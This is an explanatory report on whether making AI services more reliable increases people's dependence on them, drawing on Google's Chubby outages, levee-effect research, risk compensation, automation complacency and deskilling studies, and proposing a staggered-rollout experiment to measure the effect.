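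The British regime for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must map the resources behind its important services, manage the risk from changes, test its response to severe disruptions and prepare for the end of a contract. These duties would address several weaknesses that OpenAI described in its write-ups, especially changes that reached too many servers at once.

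However, the supplier duties apply only after the Treasury designates a supplier. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not designating any and urged it to act by the end of the year. Older outsourcing rules still require British banks to plan for losing an important supplier, including a "stressed exit" in which the supplier fails suddenly. But no bank can see how many others plan to use the same backup, which is the problem *The AI Resilience Gap* identified.

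Supervisors could find out how dependent firms are by asking them to name their backups and then running a joint exercise based on the outages of 3 September, in which Claude fails first and ChatGPT follows 80 minutes later. Firms would have to show which work they could still do, including any that depends on staff who are out of practice. A bank could switch smoothly to its backup and still be exposed to silent failures, so a separate exercise could test for these by giving the main model, the backup and human staff the same difficult cases.

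## Do reliability improvements make people more dependent?

Reliability improvements can make people more dependent, as Google's engineers found with one of their systems. But studies of levees, seat belts and face masks suggest that people often offset only part of the added safety by taking more risks, and sometimes offset none of it. No published study appears to have measured whether patches to a language model make its users more dependent.

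### Why Google switched off Chubby

Chubby is Google's lock service, a program that helps many computers agree on which of them is in charge of a job. Other Google systems also use it to store small files and find one another's addresses. Chubby typically keeps five copies of its data, and the global version spreads those copies across distant regions, so it rarely fails.

In *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, Burrows (2006) reports that Google's developers tended to treat Chubby as if it were always available. One team built a system in which hundreds of machines began a recovery procedure lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby put a different copy in charge. This multiplied the effects of a single failure by a hundred, in both duration and the number of machines affected. Google's engineers first responded by reviewing teams' plans, supplying code that shielded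 programs from Chubby's outages, and using each postmortem both to fix Chubby and to make other services less sensitive to its outages.

Global Chubby failed so rarely that teams kept adding dependencies on it. When it did fail, other services failed too, often in ways the public noticed. Google's engineers therefore began deliberately switching it off for a while in any quarter when real failures had not used up the permitted downtime. With a target of 99.99% availability, for example, a 90-day quarter would allow about 13 minutes of downtime. The planned outages revealed which services could not work without Chubby, soon after developers had added the dependency.

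*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability engineering, explains that users build on the service they actually get, whatever the provider promised. It advises engineers not to exceed their targets by much and suggests slowing some requests as an alternative to planned outages.

Chubby's reliability clearly concealed how much developers depended on it, but the case is weaker evidence that reliability caused that dependence. Burrows found that developers seldom thought about failure, so they might have built on a less reliable Chubby just as carelessly until outages forced them to change. Google's accounts also don't include the number of dependencies that the planned outages uncovered.

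A chatbot vendor would find it hard to copy Google's planned outages. Google's engineers were interrupting colleagues, whom they could warn and help, but OpenAI would be interrupting strangers, some of them doing urgent work. A planned outage also can't show whether people would notice a wrong answer.

### The levee effect

In the 1940s the geographer Gilbert White described a similar problem with levees, the embankments built along rivers. Levees prevent frequent small floods, which encourages people to build on the floodplain, so a rare flood that overtops the levee does more damage. Years without a flood can also make residents feel safe and prepare less.

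White's group at the University of Chicago later found that average US flood losses had kept rising despite $4 billion spent on protection in the 21 years after 1936, according to Resources' *The rush to build below the flood marks*. But the country was also growing, so losses might have risen even without levees.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, addressed this problem by comparing how the pace of building changed in areas that gained a levee and in areas without one. If the two kinds of area would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change is due to the levee. They found that new levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect weakened but lasted for decades.

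Even an effect this large can leave people safer on average. Suppose a floodplain has 100 houses, and builders would add another 100 without a levee. If each house has a 10% chance of flooding in any year, an average of 20 houses flood each year. With a levee, builders add 150 houses, but the chance of flooding falls to 1%, so the average drops to 2.5. The extra building offsets only a small part of the levee's benefit. But when the rare flood comes, it reaches 250 houses instead of 200, and their owners may be less prepared.

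Regulation can also weaken the effect. In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding, Lin and colleagues used about 70 years of American land-use data and thousands of levee systems. Development sped up more on protected floodplains than in the surrounding counties, but in some places it slowed after levee construction. They suggest that laws and regulations may gradually have reversed the levee effect.

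Fusinato, Kobiyama and Madruga de Brito (2026), in *When risk reduction backfires*, reviewed 56 case studies of protection that may have increased risk. They judged the evidence of this effect conclusive in 39 studies, while only three reported that the effect was absent or reduced. However, 24 of the studies looked only at exposure, such as the number of buildings, and the reviewers note that more buildings don't prove that people are less prepared.

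Memories of past disasters may help explain the exceptions. In Brisbane, Australia, people living below a dam still did not feel safe and kept taking precautions because they had been through earlier floods. This fits the idea that visible failures keep people prepared, though it also suggests that people can stay prepared for some time after the failures stop.

Nicholas Pinter, a geologist quoted by UC Davis, recommends levees where they protect concentrated, valuable property that is already there. Similarly, repairing an AI tool that a hospital already relies on protects existing users, but if the repair leads the hospital to close its manual system, the hospital becomes more exposed to the tool's failures.

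### How much added safety do people give back?

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when protection improves. In the worst case, the added risks cancel out all the benefit of the protection.

Drivers do not seem to compensate for wearing seat belts by driving more dangerously. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from every American jurisdiction and found no significant support for the theory that they do. Wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by significantly less than the government had estimated.

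The evidence on face masks is more mixed. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and the differing dates of state and county mask orders in the United States. After the orders, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more often. The overall effect on transmission was unclear.

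In a field experiment, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that masks reduced the distance between people. The researchers then made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that a mask only halved the risk of infection and brought people 15 cm closer. Even then, they concluded that the closer distance offset at most part of the mask's protection.

Studies of cyclists also disagree. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. It also cites a meta-analysis that found helmets protected cyclists from injury, with limited evidence of any negative effect.

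These results count against a general rule that people offset any safety gain by taking more risk. But they may be too reassuring about AI systems. Seat belts do not prevent minor collisions, so drivers still get frequent reminders of danger. A patch that makes outages rare removes such reminders, as a levee does by preventing small floods. Drivers can also slow down within seconds, while a firm may need months to rebuild a fallback.

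### Why people check reliable machines less

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) how automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they don't practise. When the machine fails, an out-of-practice operator has to handle an unusual situation. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which seldom require human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

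Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of this argument in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. When the system's reliability was constant, they caught about 33% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between about 56% and 88%, they caught about 82%. Participants with no other task caught nearly all the failures, so the misses came from how busy participants directed their attention.

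In a later review, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey also attributed complacency to how people divide their attention and found it worse under a heavy mental load. However, the 1993 experiment mainly shows the danger of steady reliability, and we can't use it to estimate how much checking declines when a system's average accuracy rises.

Research on visual search gives some idea of how rarity affects checking. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in 100 did, they missed 30%. They still missed fewer tools overall, 0.3 per 100 images instead of 3.5, because there were so few to miss. However, participants had to look at every image, whereas a chatbot's users can decide not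 to check an answer.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people checking a system's output follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. For example, a lawyer might accept a chatbot's invented citation or overlook a real case that it failed to mention. A patch that removes invented citations prevents only the first error.

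Better reliability can also correct too little trust. People often ignore warning systems that give false alarms, so a patch that reduces false alarms could lead people to use a valuable guardrail they had been switching off. Their increased reliance on it would be justified.

### When a more accurate system lets more errors through

The following invented figures show how a patch could reduce a model's mistakes but increase the number that reach other people.

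| | Before the patch | After, with the same checking | After, with less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Share of errors that users catch | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Answers with an unnoticed error | 1% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Suppose users catch 80% of a system's errors, and a patch then removes 60% of the errors. If users still catch 80% of those that remain, unnoticed errors also fall by 60%. If they catch only 40%, unnoticed errors rise by 20%. Unnoticed errors increase whenever the catch rate drops below 50%. This might happen without users becoming careless, because a patch may fix the obvious errors first and leave the subtle ones.

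Checking less can also be sensible. Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and fixing an unnoticed error takes 30. Before the patch, a user who checks every answer spends an average of 1.3 minutes per answer, including time spent fixing the errors they miss, and a user who never checks spends 1.5. After the patch, those averages fall to 1.12 and 0.6 minutes. A user who stops checking after the patch therefore misses twice as many errors as they did before it, but spends less than half as much time on checking and fixing.

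Users can judge when it is safe to check a system's work less often if they suffer the consequences of its mistakes. If a client or patient suffers them instead, the user may stop checking too soon. If the system later gets worse, as Claude Code did in March 2026, a user who has stopped checking may not notice for some time.

### Do people check language models less as they improve?

Recent experiments show that how an answer is presented affects how much people rely on it, but they show little about the effect of accuracy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

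It also describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in images. The researchers tried a permanent warning, highlighting for uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at judging when to trust the model. Some groups became more confident after relying on it poorly.

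Giving people a way to check a chatbot's answers is not enough. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some checked the chatbot's answers by asking the same chatbot. When a chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm than if it was colder. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, its sycophancy tests could not show whether users had become less likely to notice the model's mistakes.

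*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closest to the question. People judged answers more efficiently, with no overall loss of accuracy, when they saw either relevant passages from a document or an explanation by a language model. They also trusted the system more when they saw the explanations. The researchers suggest that participants accepted more answers, inferred that the system was accurate, and so trusted it more. They warn that in practice this trust could lead people to check answers less critically. The claim that reliability improvements increase dependence requires this kind of feedback, but the feedback is the researchers' interpretation, and the experiment did not compare people before and after an improvement in accuracy.

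Surveys suggest that many people already rely on AI output without checking it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than a third of users verified AI-generated content, and another in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Over half of the employees reported mistakes at work because of this reliance. But a single survey can't show whether people used to check more or, if they did, whether better models caused the change.

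*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Explanations also helped when checking the answer was much easier than solving the problem. To keep people checking, a vendor could therefore pair a reliability patch with a feature that makes checking easier, such as a link to the exact passage behind each claim.

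### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some doctors now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the study had no comparison group, and differences in the patients or the season could have contributed.

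A larger Norwegian study found no such loss after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
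|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the only significant change was the improvement among less experienced doctors while they had AI. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after AI than before, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds were 31% lower. Although the two studies counted different growths, the Norwegian result makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible.

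The findings may conflict because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, it is less worrying for a permanent return to manual work than for a sudden outage, when people have no time to readjust.

Neither study randomly assigned doctors to use AI, and the Norwegian doctors gained experience as the trial went on, which could have hidden some skill loss. Six of the 13 did worse after AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same. Training with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality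 measures.

Randomised studies of programming give stronger evidence of cause and effect, but they measure how well people learn a skill, not whether they lose one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and did not finish significantly faster. The assistant probably caused the difference, because developers were randomly assigned to have it or not. But those who asked it to explain ideas learned more than those who let it write the code.

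An earlier experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) found no harm to learning. They taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 and gave about half of them an AI code generator. The group with the generator completed more of the training tasks and did slightly better on tests a week later, though the difference in test scores could have been due to chance. The effect of AI on learning therefore seems to depend on the task and how people use the assistant.

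None of these studies compared a better AI with a worse one. They can show what happens when people gain or lose AI help, but not what happens when a patch improves a system they already use. If skills decline mainly because people hand work over to the AI, a patch would worsen the decline only if it led them to hand over more.

### Can anyone isolate the effect of a patch?

Reliability improvements plausibly make people more dependent. Levees caused more building, steady automation made people miss failures, and AI help reduced learning in at least one randomised experiment. But no published study appears to separate the effect of a post-incident patch on dependence from the effects of price, new capabilities and habit, so we can't say how large that effect is.

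Ordinary usage records aren't enough to establish why people use a system more, because vendors change several things at once. For example, Anthropic repaired Claude Code's caching bug on 10 April 2026, and by 16 April it was adjusting the program for a new model, Opus 4.7. If people used Claude Code more in May, the cause could have been the repair, the new model or habit.

A vendor could measure the effect with a staggered rollout, in which every customer gets the patch but chance decides when. Suppose 320 organisations use the same AI service for drafting reports, and the vendor has fixed a fault that sometimes makes the service stop halfway through a report. The test would work as follows:

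1. The vendor randomly assigns half the organisations to get the patch now and half to get it in three months. It assigns whole organisations because colleagues share advice and habits.
2. It keeps the model, price and other features the same for both groups until the test ends.
3. It records how many reports each group hands to the service, and researchers plant the same harmless mistakes in some drafts to see how many people catch. Participants agree to this in advance.
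4. Near the end of the three months, each organisation works without the service for a day, and researchers measure how much of the planned work it completes to an acceptable standard.

If the patched group catches fewer of the same planted mistakes, its members are checking less carefully. Results from the day without the service give an estimate of the share of tasks with a working fallback (f in the earlier harm accounting).

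| Result in the patched group | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| More use, and as much work completed without AI | The patch increased use but not dependence |
| More use, and less work completed without AI | The patch increased dependence |
| No difference on either measure | Any growth in dependence over those months had another cause |

The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose organisations without the patch complete 80% of their tasks on the day without AI, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%. If every task were independent, they would need about 1,100 tasks in each group. But tasks within one organisation tend to succeed or fail together. With 20 tasks per organisation and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, researchers would need about 3,200 tasks, or 160 organisations, in each group.

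The vendor should also tell only half of the patched organisations about the fix. If use rises only among the organisations that were told, the announcement changed their behaviour more than the better service did. A vendor that wanted to limit overreliance could then advertise fixes more carefully.

Three months is long enough to see whether people check less, but probably too short for an organisation to lose its skilled staff or cancel a contract with a second supplier. The vendor could follow the organisations for longer, but it would be unfair to withhold a useful repair for years, or to delay repairing a dangerous fault at all.

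The day without AI could also change the dependence it is meant to measure. Like Google's planned outages, it would show organisations where they lack a fallback, and many would then create one. Researchers should therefore treat each organisation's first such day as the main result. If a staggered rollout were already under way, researchers could also use unplanned outages, such as those of 3 September 2026, to compare how patched and unpatched organisations coped on the same morning.
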